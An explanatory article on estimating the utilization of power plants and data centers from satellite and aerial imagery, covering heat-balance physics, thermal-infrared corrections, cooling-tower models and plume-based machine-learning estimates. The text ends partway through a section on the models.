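# Remote sensing of how hard industrial facilities are running, from power plants to AI data centers

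## What it means to measure how hard a facility is running

Remote sensing is the observation of places from a distance, usually with cameras and other sensors on satellites or aircraft. Analysts have long used it to work out what equipment an industrial site has. They also use it to estimate how much of that equipment is running, which requires different evidence.

Two identical coal-fired power plants, one idle and one at full load, have the same boiler houses, chimneys and cooling towers. If each plant can generate 1,000 MW of electricity, an analyst measuring these structures in an overhead photograph would estimate a capacity of 1,000 MW for both. The plants differ only in their signs of operation. At the working plant, vapor rises from the towers, the cooling water comes out warm and the coal pile shrinks between deliveries.

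A facility's *capacity* is the most power it can generate or, for a consumer such as a data center, draw. Its *load* is the power it is generating or drawing at a given moment. *Utilization* is load divided by capacity, either at one moment or averaged over a period. Engineers call a power plant's utilization its capacity factor. A 1,000 MW plant that is generating 600 MW has a utilization of 0.6. If it averages 0.6 over 30 days, it generates 1,000 MW × 0.6 × 720 hours, or 432,000 megawatt-hours.

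Data centers also have a *compute utilization*, the share of the chips' peak operations per second that a computation achieves. A data center can draw nearly its maximum power while its chips reach less than half of their peak operations per second, and its heat depends on the power it draws.

An outsider who checks a report needs both capacity and utilization, because operators usually report an amount, such as electricity sold, carbon dioxide emitted, or computation done. Capacity alone only sets an upper limit. The plant above cannot have produced more than 720,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days, but it could have produced any smaller amount. Utilization is only a fraction of capacity, so it can't be converted into an amount on its own. *First light, real insight* (2026), from the British thermal-imaging company SatVu, describes a night image of the Gorgon liquefied natural gas plant in Western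 Australia as showing it at 50% of operational capacity. To turn that into tonnes of gas, a reader must know how much the plant can produce. Errors in the two factors also compound, so an analyst who overestimates each by 10% overestimates the amount by 21%.

Remote sensing is unnecessary where facilities have meters that outsiders can trust, but for power plants this is true only in some places. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) explains that continuous chimney monitors give reliable emissions figures, but they are costly, need specialist teams to calibrate them, and in some countries cover only the largest emitters. More commonly, operators calculate emissions from the quantity and quality of the fuel they burned, so the accuracy of the result depends on their records. The paper's own method uses models to estimate utilization from visible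 vapor plumes, and the researchers then multiply this by capacity. They take the capacity from an inventory that includes each generating unit's operating dates, because once a plant closes one of its four units, its utilization must be measured against a smaller capacity.

### The heat balance

Heat is an attractive signal because conservation of energy ties it to load. A power plant with efficiency *e* turns the fraction *e* of its fuel's heat into electricity. To generate an amount of power P it needs heat at the rate P/*e*, and whatever does not become electricity has to leave the site:

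Heat rejection = P/*e* − P = P × (1/*e* − 1)

For a nuclear plant with an efficiency of 33%, the term in brackets is 2.03, so a plant generating 1,000 MW of electricity rejects about 2,000 MW of heat, nearly all of it through its cooling water or cooling towers. A coal plant at 40% rejects 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, but part of that goes up the chimney with the exhaust gas, so measuring only the cooling system would underestimate the heat rejected.

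In practice the analyst runs the formula backwards, from an estimate of heat H to the load:

P = H × *e*/(1 − *e*)

The estimate of electrical output is therefore sensitive to the assumed efficiency. With 2,000 MW of waste heat, an efficiency of 33% gives 985 MW of electricity and 35% gives 1,077 MW, a 9% difference from two percentage points. Efficiency also tends to fall when a plant runs below full load, so half the electricity comes with somewhat more than half the heat. Using the full-load efficiency throughout will overstate the plant's output at part load.

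A data center is simpler because nearly all the electricity it draws turns to heat. It exports no electricity and does no mechanical work outside its walls, and the light that leaves along optical fibers carries a trivial amount of energy. A data center building that draws 147 MW therefore gives off about 147 MW of heat, and the calculation requires no efficiency figure. This is about a fourteenth of the heat the nuclear plant gives off.

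That 147 MW is the load of the whole building, including fans, pumps, chillers and power-conversion losses. The analyst must subtract this overhead to get the IT power, which goes to servers and networking. If the overhead adds 20% to the IT power, 147 MW of heat corresponds to about 122 MW of IT power.

The balance determines how much heat must leave, but not how it leaves. Most of it is carried away by moving air, warm water or water vapor, and very little leaves as radiation. Suppose the 147 MW building has a roof of 50,000 square meters, all of it 10 °C warmer than the surrounding ground. The roof would stand out clearly in a thermal image, but its extra radiation would come to about 3 MW, or 2% of the heat. The noon sun can deliver about 50 MW to the same roof. A thermal image shows only surface temperatures, so an analyst has to know how the cooling equipment works to convert them to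 megawatts.

### From radiation to temperature

Every object emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it gets warmer. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*, an entry in an online reference on Earth-observation satellites, lists the two bands that satellites use, 3 to 5 micrometers (mid-wave) and 8 to 14 micrometers (long-wave). Both lie in atmospheric windows, wavelength ranges in which air absorbs little radiation. Some detectors respond directly to the arriving photons, and others warm up slightly and change their electrical resistance. Calibration converts the electrical signal from either type into radiance, the power arriving per unit of area, direction and wavelength.

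The next step uses Planck's law, which gives the radiance B(T) of an ideal emitter at temperature T. Solving it in reverse yields the temperature that an ideal emitter would need in order to produce the measured radiance. This is the *apparent temperature*. It equals the true one only if the surface is an ideal emitter and the air has no effect, and neither holds. To a good approximation the sensor receives

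L = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × L(sky)] + L(air)

Here ε is the *emissivity*, or how strongly the surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. The second term is radiation from the sky that reflects off the surface, which reflects more if it emits less. τ is the share of the radiation that gets through the atmosphere, and L(air) is the radiation that the air emits towards the sensor.

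Emissivity can cause the largest errors. Suppose a roof is at 27 °C under a clear sky that emits about as much long-wave radiation as a surface at −43 °C. If we ignore the air between the roof and the sensor, a roof with an emissivity of 0.95, roughly that of many non-metallic materials, appears about 2.5 °C too cold. A bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.3 appears to be at about −15 °C, more than 40 °C too cold, because it emits weakly and reflects much of the faint radiation from the sky. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces test images, taken at night from a light aircraft, that show real cases. The dark shapes around the docks at Birkenhead in England are probably metal-roofed buildings, and two buildings at the nearby Stanlow refinery appear as black rectangles among the hot equipment. A reader who assumed that dark buildings were cold and therefore idle could be wrong about both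 the temperature and the activity.

The atmosphere mostly weakens contrast. If 80% of the radiation gets through, two surfaces that differ by 10 °C appear to differ by about 8 °C. Water vapor causes most of the absorption, so images have less contrast on humid days. Processing methods correct for this with weather data or by comparing two neighboring wavelength bands. No method corrects for thick cloud, which hides the surface in the thermal infrared. A slanted view adds another error because it brings walls and the sides of equipment into pixels that would otherwise contain only roof.

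For a surface near 27 °C, one extra degree raises the radiance by about 4% at 4 micrometers, in the mid-wave infrared, but by only 1.5% at 11 micrometers, in the long-wave infrared. Mid-wave sensors therefore respond more sharply to warm equipment. By day they also pick up reflected sunlight, which has almost no effect in the long-wave band, so mid-wave images are easier to interpret when taken at night.

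Pixel size is another limit, because a sensor averages the signal across the area each pixel covers. A cooling unit 10 meters square and 20 °C warmer than its surroundings fills 1% of a pixel 100 meters across and raises that pixel's apparent temperature by roughly 0.2 °C. The same unit fills several 3.5-meter pixels, which show the full 20 °C difference.

Analysts can avoid much of the error from emissivity by comparing the same surface at different times. The emissivity of a dry roof is nearly the same in March as in April, so a change in its apparent temperature relative to a similar roof nearby is better evidence of how hard the facility is running than the temperature itself. Rain, fresh paint or a layer of dust can spoil the comparison.

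### Which satellites can look, and when

Most of the images in published work on power plants come from three of the four systems below. Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope have no thermal sensor, and analysts use them to look for visible signs such as vapor plumes.

| System | Pixel size | Thermal infrared | Revisit time | Local hour of overpass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m; 100 m in the thermal bands | Long-wave | 16 days each, 8 days together | About 10:00 |
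| Sentinel-2 (two satellites) | 10 to 60 m, depending on the band | None | 5 days | About 10:30 |
| PlanetScope (about 130 satellites) | About 3 m | None | Daily | 7:30 to 11:30 |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Mid-wave | No fixed cycle; customers order images | Day or night |

The first three systems all pass in the morning, so a gas plant that starts up for the evening peak can look idle in every image they take. They also provide fewer usable images than their revisit times suggest, because clouds obscure the site on some passes. In 90 days, the two Landsats pass a site about 11 times and the Sentinel-2 pair 18 times, including cloudy passes.

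SatVu's HotSat satellites are meant to fill the gap with fine thermal images at any hour. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and failed that December. HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March 2026, according to SatVu (2026), and began commercial service on 29 June, according to the trade publication SatNews (2026). HotSat-3 is also in orbit, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported its first images on 7 December. HotSat-2 entered service just over seven weeks after its first images, so an analyst ordering an image in early December 2026 should count on only HotSat-2, with HotSat-3 likely to follow.

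The "up to 20 daily observations" in SatVu's plans refers to a future constellation of 10 or more satellites. The 3.5-meter pixel size quoted for these satellites is the best case. HotSat-1's pixels grew to 6.8 meters at steep viewing angles, so each covered nearly four times the area. The satellite could distinguish temperature differences of about 2 °C.

### The order of work

The signal used to estimate utilization depends largely on the site's equipment. A plant that returns its cooling water to a lake leaves a warm patch on the surface, one with large evaporative towers makes plumes, and an air-cooled data center has rows of fans on its roof or beside its walls. The best signals come from something the facility cannot run without. Waste heat meets this test because a thermal power plant has to get rid of it. The plume from a coal plant's sulfur scrubbers does not, because the plant can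 keep generating with the scrubbers switched off.

The analyst next converts the signal into load, using either a physical model, such as the heat balance, or a statistical model fitted to plants that publish their hourly output. Both methods also require the facility's capacity, which for a data center may itself be an estimate based on the cooling equipment.

The analyst then checks the estimate, ideally against metered output from the same site, or otherwise from similar sites. The check has to test the same thing the analyst claims. SatVu imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026 and interpreted the heat as a sign of activity. Two days later, the Cuban government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude, which reasonably supports the judgment that the refinery was running. A facility's operating level is much harder to estimate than whether it is running,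 and the announcement doesn't support SatVu's 50% figure for Gorgon, which the company published without metered output for comparison.

The last step is to average estimates from many images, because a single image gives the load at only one moment, while most reports cover a month or a year. Averaging estimates from 30 independent images reduces random error by a factor of more than five. It does not reduce systematic errors, such as those from using an emissivity that is always wrong in the same direction or from taking every image at ten in the morning.

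## Measuring heat in cooling water and cooling towers

An analyst who knows a plant's waste heat can use the heat balance to calculate its load. Calculating the waste heat requires the flow of water or air carrying it away, but a thermal image gives only temperatures. Images rarely show this flow, so most of the methods below measure it, model it or do without it.

### The two formulas

For cooling water, heat equals mass flow times specific heat times the rise in temperature:

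H = m × c × (T(out) − T(in))

The heat carried away by cooling water, in watts, is the flow in kilograms per second times the water's specific heat, about 4,186 joules per kilogram per °C, times the temperature rise in °C. Suppose a nuclear plant draws 40 cubic meters of water (40,000 kilograms) a second from a lake and returns it 12 °C warmer. The heat is 40,000 × 4,186 × 12, or about 2,000 MW, which is what a nuclear plant generating 1,000 MW of electricity rejects. An error of 1 °C in the temperature rise changes this estimate by about 8%, and a 10% error in the flow changes it by 10%.

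If the pumps run at a constant rate, the analyst can estimate the heat output without knowing the flow, by comparing the temperature rise with the rise at full load. A rise half as large means the plant is releasing half as much heat. This method fails when the operator switches off a pump, because the same heat then causes a larger temperature rise in the reduced flow.

A wet cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, so the air's temperature reveals only part of what it carries. The right quantity is *enthalpy*, the air's heat content including its water vapor:

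H = m(air) × (h(out) − h(in)), where h ≈ 1.006 × T + w × (2,501 + 1.86 × T)

The enthalpy h is in kilojoules per kilogram of dry air, T is in °C, and w is the mass of vapor per kilogram of dry air. The number 2,501 is the heat, in kilojoules, needed to evaporate a kilogram of water at 0 °C.

*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) examines a cooling tower with twelve fan-driven units, called cells, at a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States. Each cell has an opening 5 meters in radius, and air leaves it at about 6 meters per second. Together the cells move about 5,650 cubic meters of air a second, which contains roughly 6,290 kg of dry air. If the air enters at 20 °C and 60% relative humidity and leaves saturated at 30.5 °C, its enthalpy rises from 42 to 102 kilojoules per kilogram, and the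 tower rejects about 378 MW. Less than a fifth of this heat warms the air, and the rest leaves in water vapor. To lose that much heat, the plant's actual water flow of 13.9 cubic meters a second would have to cool by 6.5 °C. An outsider can't calculate the heat from the water at this tower, because the water runs through closed pipes.

| Quantity | Usual source for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Temperature of discharged water | Thermal image, if the water reaches the surface before it mixes |
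| Temperature of intake water | Thermal image, if the surface matches the depth of the intake |
| Water flow | Pump ratings, plant documents or an assumption |
| Temperature of tower exhaust | Thermal image, after correction |
| Humidity of tower exhaust | Assumption that the air is saturated |
| Temperature and humidity of incoming air | Weather stations |
| Area of fan openings | Sharp visible image |
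| Number of fans running | Sharp thermal or visible image |
| Speed of tower exhaust | Fan specifications or an assumption |

In the tower example, an error of 1 °C in the exhaust temperature changes the heat estimate by about 8%. The exhaust temperature is also hard to interpret without weather data. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter for engineers, explains that a tower always gives off whatever heat load the plant imposes. The tower's size and the air's wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, determine how warm the tower must be to do so. The same tower can therefore look warmer on a humid day than on a dry one at the same load.

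### Warm water from orbit

Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes a US Department of Energy test of how well satellites could observe waste heat. The test used the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), a satellite that was photographing power plants by mid-2000. It recorded 15 wavelength bands, with pixels of 5 meters in the visible bands and 20 meters in the thermal ones. The department's Savannah River National Laboratory took measurements on the ground at five nuclear plants with their operators' permission. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, discharged into the ocean. Comanche Peak and H. B. Robinson used cooling lakes, Turkey Point used canals, and Vogtle had natural draft towers. Over about two years, the satellite captured 10 to 33 clear images of each cooling system, or one every three to ten weeks.

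In principle, the water formula applies to a plant on a lake or coast. The Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants* explains that it works if the analyst can measure the discharge's flow and temperature before it mixes with the surrounding water. Otherwise, the analyst has to add up the extra heat across the whole warm layer. The layer's thickness depends on how strongly the wind stirs it, and a thermal image shows only the surface. Comanche Peak is harder still to measure because its intake and discharge pipes are about ten meters below the surface.

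The laboratory used three-dimensional simulations of the water to account for mixing. An analyst can run such a simulation at several heat loads and see which one reproduces the temperature map. This requires much more knowledge of the site than the formula does, including the shape and depth of the water body, the weather and the pumping rate. Currents can also affect the estimate. In one image of Pilgrim, the warm plume heads straight out to sea, while in another it drifts past the plant's intake. If the plant draws in its own warm water, both the intake and the discharge get warmer, and an analyst who used the open sea's temperature as the intake temperature would overestimate the heat.

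The temperature measurements themselves had large errors. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* (Pendergast and Kurzeja, 2002) compared 16 MTI images with buoys at six points near Pilgrim. At the four buoys in open water, the root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 3.5 °C. Averaging three of the buoys reduced it to 2.8 °C. Part of the error arose because the buoys measured water 30 cm down, while the satellite measured the top fraction of a millimeter. After allowing for this difference, the researchers estimated the satellite's own error at 2.7 to 3.4 °C for single buoys. If a plant warms its water by 12 °C, a 3 °C error in measuring that rise makes the heat estimate wrong by 25%.

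Taking both temperatures from one image helps, because an error common to the whole image cancels in the subtraction. The cancellation was imperfect on MTI, because its three detector arrays gave readings of the same water that differed by 0.2 to 1.7 °C. Errors were largest at the two buoys within one or two pixels of land. At one, the satellite's readings averaged 5 °C or more too warm. At the other, in a narrow canal, the root mean square error reached about 13 °C, probably because the 20-meter pixels there included roads and buildings. These problems also affect coastal and riverside sites that outsiders monitor without buoys, such as the reactors at Yongbyon in North Korea, where a warm discharge is one sign of operation.

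### Heat leaving a lake's surface

A cooling lake loses the plant's heat through its surface, so the loss might be measured there. *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* (Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, 2007) uses close-up thermal images, which show small patches of different temperatures on the water. The patches form because surface water sinks as it cools and warmer water replaces it. Laboratory tank tests had shown that the temperature contrast between patches grows in proportion to the heat leaving the water.

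The team took more than a thousand images from a 6-meter mast on a boat at the H. B. Robinson and Comanche Peak lakes. The Robinson lake receives about 1,800 MW of waste heat and the Comanche Peak lake about 4,500 MW. The team filtered out camera noise and large-scale gradients, then compared the remaining variation in the images with heat losses calculated from water temperature and weather. The correlation was 0.89 at Robinson and 0.77 at Comanche Peak. Wind breaks up the patches that produce this variation, and the correlation at Robinson was 0.58 before the team corrected for wind speed.

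The method is attractive because it uses variation within an image and needs neither an accurate absolute temperature nor a pumping rate. But the patches are far too small for a satellite with 20-meter pixels, and the measured heat loss includes heat that the lake absorbed from the sun. Robinson's 1,800 MW averages only about 200 watts per square meter over the lake's 9.2 square kilometers. The heat losses in the study ranged from 200 to 1,400 watts per square meter, so anyone converting them to plant load must map the whole lake and subtract the heat it would lose without the plant.

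In cold climates, ice provides a cruder measure that a satellite can see. Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, in *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, simulated the lake of a gas-fired plant at Midland, Michigan, which receives 200 to 500 MW of heat, through the winter of 2008–2009. The simulated ice cover followed estimates from aerial and ground photographs on 16 days. The researchers then changed the heat load in the simulation:

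| Heat load, relative to actual | Simulated average ice cover |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 75% |
| Actual | 56% |
| Double | 20% |
| Triple | 6% |

Average ice cover could therefore indicate average power over a winter, but a single image could not, because the observed cover rose from about 5% on 16 February to 91% on 24 February. Different assumptions about snow depth and radiation from the sky moved the simulated average cover between 60% and 70%, and a 10-point difference corresponds to roughly a quarter of the plant's heat load. The relation in the table also applies to one lake in one winter, and only the row for the actual load is supported by observations.

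### Natural draft towers

In a natural draft tower, warm, moist air rises because it is lighter than the air outside. The tower's dimensions and the difference in density determine how much air moves, so the analyst does not need to guess a fan speed. A balance of energy and momentum can therefore link exhaust temperature to the heat the tower releases.

*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports six field studies of the two towers at Vogtle, in Georgia, done in preparation for MTI. The team recorded visible and infrared images from the ground, along with the weather, temperatures inside the towers and the plant's power output. In one study, the infrared images showed the plume's maximum temperature falling with the power as a reactor shut down, in agreement with the energy and momentum balance. This is good evidence that plume temperature follows load at one site over a short period,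 when the weather changes little. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could read the power from one image, because the team had the plant's records and measurements inside the towers.

The team also tried to estimate power from the plume's volume. They calculated volumes from camcorder images taken at three angles and compared them with simulated plumes. The camera volumes were typically 20 to 30% too large, and one was twice the simulated volume. Real and simulated plumes agreed less well when the plumes were small or the wind was gusty. Analysts could correct for a consistent excess of 20 to 30%, but an occasional factor of two is much harder to handle. Using the method from orbit would also require a large, stable plume, two visible-light images from different angles and the plume's shadow on the ground.

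### Mechanical draft towers

Data centers that cool with evaporating water generally use mechanical draft towers, in which fans move the air. At the rate in the worked example, each cell rejects about 31 MW, so a 147 MW data center building would need about five cells. The fans make these towers harder to interpret because operators can change the heat rejection by switching fans on or off or, in some towers, by changing their speed. A rise in load may therefore appear as more running fans with hardly any change in temperature.

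The exhaust is also difficult to see. Thermal sensors use wavelengths at which air absorbs little radiation, and a gas that absorbs little also emits little, so a sensor detects whatever lies behind the warm air. *Remote technology sees through ice, snow and hot air* (2008), a news release from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a proposal by the imaging scientist Carl Salvaggio's group to infer the air's temperature from the fan blades, supports and motors that it flows past.

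A cooling tower's fan blade can look too cold for the same reason as a metal roof. Radiation bounces between the walls inside the tower's opening, or throat, which brings the throat as a whole closer to an ideal emitter. In *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets*, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2007) modeled the tower as this kind of cavity and compared the result with infrared images taken from a helicopter of an operating tower at Savannah River. The tower's plume, which contains more water vapor than the surrounding air, also absorbs and emits radiation between the tower and the sensor.

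Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, built a look-up table for correcting a tower's apparent temperature to its true temperature. They simulated the radiation leaving a tower under a range of conditions and recorded the difference between the two temperatures for each combination. The corrections were about 1 to 9 °C. In the worked example, an exhaust reading 9 °C too low would reduce the estimated heat from 378 MW to about 135 MW, so an analyst who skipped the correction could conclude that the tower was running at about a third of its actual load.

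The correction requires facts about the tower. In *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, Aleman and Garrett (2015) reduce the table's 32,400 combinations to an equation with seven inputs: the tower's outside temperature, the emissivity of the fan blades, the effective temperature of the sky, the viewing angle, the air temperature, the dew point and the length of plume in the line of sight. In their example, for a camera about 350 feet up, the equation gives an apparent temperature 1.8 °C too low when fan blades are in view. Lowering the blades' emissivity from 0.9 to 0.7 increases the error to 3.9 °C, and an analyst can't determine that emissivity from a satellite image.

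### From exhaust temperature to heat rejection

Aleman and Garrett's model calculates how much heat a cooling tower rejects from the exhaust temperature measured in an image. It starts with an assumed temperature for the hot water entering the tower. An inner model then calculates evaporation and heat transfer layer by layer as the water falls through the packing and meets the air, which gives the temperature and humidity of the exhaust. The program adjusts the assumed water temperature until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the one from the image. The heat rejection is then the change in the enthalpy of the air or water as it passes through the tower. The user supplies the airflow when the fans are on, and the model calculates it from buoyancy and wind when they are off.

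The image often does not resolve the throat, and at viewing angles more than about 45° from vertical, the casing around the fan hides it completely. In either case, the program calculates an average temperature for everything in view, including the tower's roof deck and the outside of the casings, and matches that instead. The estimate is much less certain if the view contains only deck and casing, which are further removed from the hot water. Some towers are easier to measure because they spread the hot water over open decks on top, in direct view of a sensor.

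Besides the weather and viewing angles, the program's user must supply the water flow, the airflow, the dimensions of the tower and the surface area of the packing inside it. The program can estimate the water flow from the area of the deck, but the packing can't be seen from above.

Towers at the Savannah River site provided the test data. *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)* (2005) describes the first set, from a six-cell tower. The laboratory measured air and water temperatures, humidity and exhaust speed, took thermal images from helicopters and used operators' logbooks to determine which fans were on. Aleman and Garrett compared the model with measurements from this tower, labeled F, and another, labeled H. The last column below divides the root mean square error by the measured cooling. If the water flow is steady, this ratio is also the typical error in the heat rejection.

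| Tower and fans | Measured cooling of the water | Modeled cooling | Root mean square error | Error relative to measured cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, fan on | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.75 °C | 24% |
| F, fan off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.72 °C | 89% |
| H, fan on | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.91 °C | 26% |
| H, fan off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.85 °C | 65% |

These comparisons used conditions measured at the tower, not thermal images, so an estimate from an image would also include the errors of the temperature correction. With the fans on, single estimates were off by about a quarter. The average was almost exact for tower F but 16% too low for tower H, a *bias*, or systematic error, that more images would not remove. With the fans off, single estimates were nearly useless, which is a serious limitation for the model's original purpose. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes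 imagery for the US government, paid for the measurements because towers at suspected weapons sites often ran for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off.

Tower H also shows that exhaust temperature can mislead an analyst, because the tower rejected more heat when its exhaust was cooler. With the fan on, the tower cooled its water by 3.55 °C, but the exhaust averaged 1.2 °C cooler than the outside air because the heat had gone into evaporating water. With the fan off, the water cooled by only 1.31 °C, but the exhaust averaged 7.3 °C warmer than the outside air. The two sets of measurements cover different parts of the year, but the direction of the effect is clear.

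### Heat from the size of a plume

Heat can also be estimated from the visible plume, without the throat's temperature. More heat puts more vapor into the air, which forms a larger cloud of droplets before the surrounding dry air evaporates them. Sobecki and colleagues tested this on the twelve-cell tower, using eight cameras on the ground to photograph the plume from all sides at once. A neural network marked the plume in each photograph. A program then took a block of space and removed every part that appeared as clear sky in any photograph, leaving the plume's volume. The team obtained 289 volumes, from about 1,300 to 2.2 million cubic meters.

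For each one, they ran a simple model of a rising plume that mixes with the air around it. They assumed that the exhaust was saturated and raised its temperature step by step until the simulated plume was as large as the real one. They then used the enthalpy formula to calculate the heat. The weather data came from 11 regional airports, and the plant's records showed how many fans were running. The team adjusted the mixing in the model because neighboring plumes shelter each other from dry air.

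With data from all 11 weather stations, the estimates averaged 343 MW, about 9% below the measured 378 MW. The study's main figure for the average error is 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data. Estimates from single plumes were much less accurate. They had a correlation of 0.60 and were off by 103 MW on average, more than a quarter of the tower's average heat. Averaging many plumes canceled most of the random error. In a test that drew cases at random, the average error was 4.5% with 50 cases and 2.4% with all 289.

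The choice of weather stations mattered more than the headline range suggests. Estimates using data from six urban and military stations averaged 98% of the measured heat, while those using five rural stations averaged 79%. The gap between air temperature and dew point controls how fast the droplets evaporate, and an error of 1 °C in this gap changes the estimated heat by 17%. The researchers did not know why the two groups of stations differed, and they could identify the better group only because they had the plant's measurements. An outsider would have to choose stations without those measurements, and would usually have one or two views from above instead of eight from the ground.

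An exact measurement of the tower's heat is not enough to determine the plant's electrical load, because the ratio between the two depends on the type of plant. This plant generates 500 to 900 MW of electricity while its tower typically rejects 400 to 700 MW, because much of the remaining heat leaves in the exhaust gas. A tower rejecting 400 MW would indicate about 500 MW of electricity at this plant but only about 200 MW at a nuclear plant. A data center avoids this problem, but the analyst must know whether all of its heat goes through the towers. Air-cooled chillers, for example, reject heat without producing vapor.

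*Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) reanalyzes the same 289 cases to improve the individual estimates. The original model explained only 36% of the variation in the measured heat, with errors of up to 118% in individual cases. Adjusting its mixing coefficients over hundreds of thousands of runs made little difference, which suggested that the main problems were the weather data and the simplified physics. A neural network that combined the plume volumes with weather and operating data explained more than 95% of the variation in cases held back from its training. Training the network required metered output from the tower itself, and the researchers have not yet tested it at another site.

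## Estimating power plant output from water vapor plumes

An analyst tracking hundreds of plants by satellite usually has only one view of each plume, which is not enough to measure its volume. The analyst can instead fit a statistical model to images of plants that publish their hourly output, then use it to estimate the output of plants that don't.

Climate TRACE has made the largest-scale estimates of power plant output from vapor plumes. The coalition, co-founded by former US vice president Al Gore, estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual facilities worldwide. Two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero, developed the method described in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*. The Climate TRACE team applied its models to about 1.2 million observations of 1,042 plants in 41 countries. Earlier studies using satellites that measure carbon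 dioxide directly had produced a few dozen observations each.

### Towers and stacks

Smoke is a weak guide to output because efficient plants and those with good pollution controls emit little that a satellite can see. The team instead used water vapor plumes from natural draft cooling towers and from the smokestacks of coal plants with wet flue gas desulfurization. This process removes sulfur from the exhaust and leaves it saturated with water. A plant can have either type of plume source, both or neither. Tower plumes are larger and wider than stack plumes, and the team built separate models for the two.

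Water vapor is invisible, so a plume appears only when some of the vapor condenses into droplets, which depends on the surrounding air as well as the plant. For example, a tower might release saturated air at 35 °C, which holds about 37 grams of vapor per kilogram of dry air, into outside air at 5 °C and 60% relative humidity, which holds about 3 grams. An equal mixture of the two is at about 20 °C and contains 20 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only about 15. Some of the excess condenses and forms a white plume.

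On a day at 30 °C and 30% humidity, the equal mixture has a temperature of 32.5 °C and contains about 22 grams of vapor. Air at that temperature can hold almost 32 grams, so nothing condenses, and the plant could be at full load without showing a plume.

The team dealt with this by discarding images of stacks taken in unfavorable weather. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* gives the cutoffs, which the researchers derived from experience with the images:

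| Air temperature | Relative humidity at which the team discarded the image |
|---|---|
| Below 14 °C | None |
| 14 °C to just under 24 °C | 26% or less |
| 24 °C to just under 32 °C | 36% or less |
| 32 °C or more | Any |

The tower models have no such filter, because tower plumes are less likely to vanish. Plumes still shrink in hot, dry weather, so the models may underestimate the output of plants in hot, dry regions, even when their images pass the filter. Wind also stretches plumes, but the models ignore it because the researchers did not find that it made much difference to accuracy, though they had no precise wind data for individual plants.

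### Choosing plants and images

A model can learn the relation between plume and output only from plants where that relation is clear. The team therefore trained only on plants with at least 500 MW of capacity, at least half of it coal. For the tower models, natural draft towers had to provide at least 70% of the plant's cooling. For the stack models, all of the coal capacity and at least 90% of total generation had to be connected to wet scrubbers. The team also marked the position of every tower and scrubbed stack by hand on aerial imagery.

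These rules left 74 tower plants: 45 in Europe, 22 in the United States and 7 in Australia. Of the 99 stack plants, 74 are in the United States and 25 are in Europe. The images date from 2015 to 2022 and come from PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. After filtering, the tower models had about 76,000 images and the stack models about 96,000, most of them from PlanetScope.

Cloud-detection software often mistakes large plumes for clouds, so a strict cloud filter would have removed many images of plants running hard. The team therefore accepted images in which the software marked up to 20% of the plant as cloudy.

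The researchers then matched each image to the plant's utilization, using only generation reported in the hour before the image. They labeled a plant "on" if its utilization was above 5%, since a few plants report very low generation when they are effectively off.

This matching turned up a couple of hundred images that showed obvious plumes while the plant reported zero generation, and a handful that showed the reverse. Most of the first group probably reflect a reporting error or a time gap between the report and the image. The team excluded these images, along with stack plants that repeatedly ran without a visible scrubber plume.

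That cleaning makes sense for training, but it leaves a set of plants whose output is easier to estimate than that of plants in general. An operator can switch off the scrubbers, or a database can list a dry scrubber as a wet one, and an outsider without generation data may not notice. Among plants without such data, the team flagged any where neither the models nor a person looking at 100 random images found a stack plume in suitable weather. This check catches a plant that never runs its scrubbers but may miss one that runs them half the time.

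### From pixels to utilization

The models work on *patches*, small squares cut from the image around each tower or stack. The rest of a power plant contains white roofs, parked vehicles and other features that have little to do with its output. Couture, O'Connor and colleagues measured the benefit of using patches in *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*, a 2020 forerunner of the method. They scored on/off models by *mean average precision*, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of images and about 0.5 for a model that always answers "on". On Sentinel-2 images of plants with cooling towers, a neural network scored 0.81 with patches and 0.68 with a square 1.5 kilometers across.

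The earlier study also tested plants that return warm water to a river, lake or sea, using Landsat's thermal band among others. Its scores for those plants were only 0.57 to 0.63, barely better than always predicting "on". These plants have no vapor plume, and there were fewer of them to train on. Plants with mechanical draft towers were also difficult because their plumes can disperse quickly. The 2024 models exclude both types of plant.

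Two types of model process the patches. The first uses *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which are sets of yes-or-no rules built in sequence so that each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The trees receive the mean, standard deviation and 90th percentile of a patch's brightness in each wavelength band, rather than the image itself. The program calculates these statistics at several patch sizes, from about 40 to 320 meters across for Sentinel-2, to cover both the mouth of the tower and the plume beyond it. If a plant has several towers, the program takes the mean, minimum and maximum across them.

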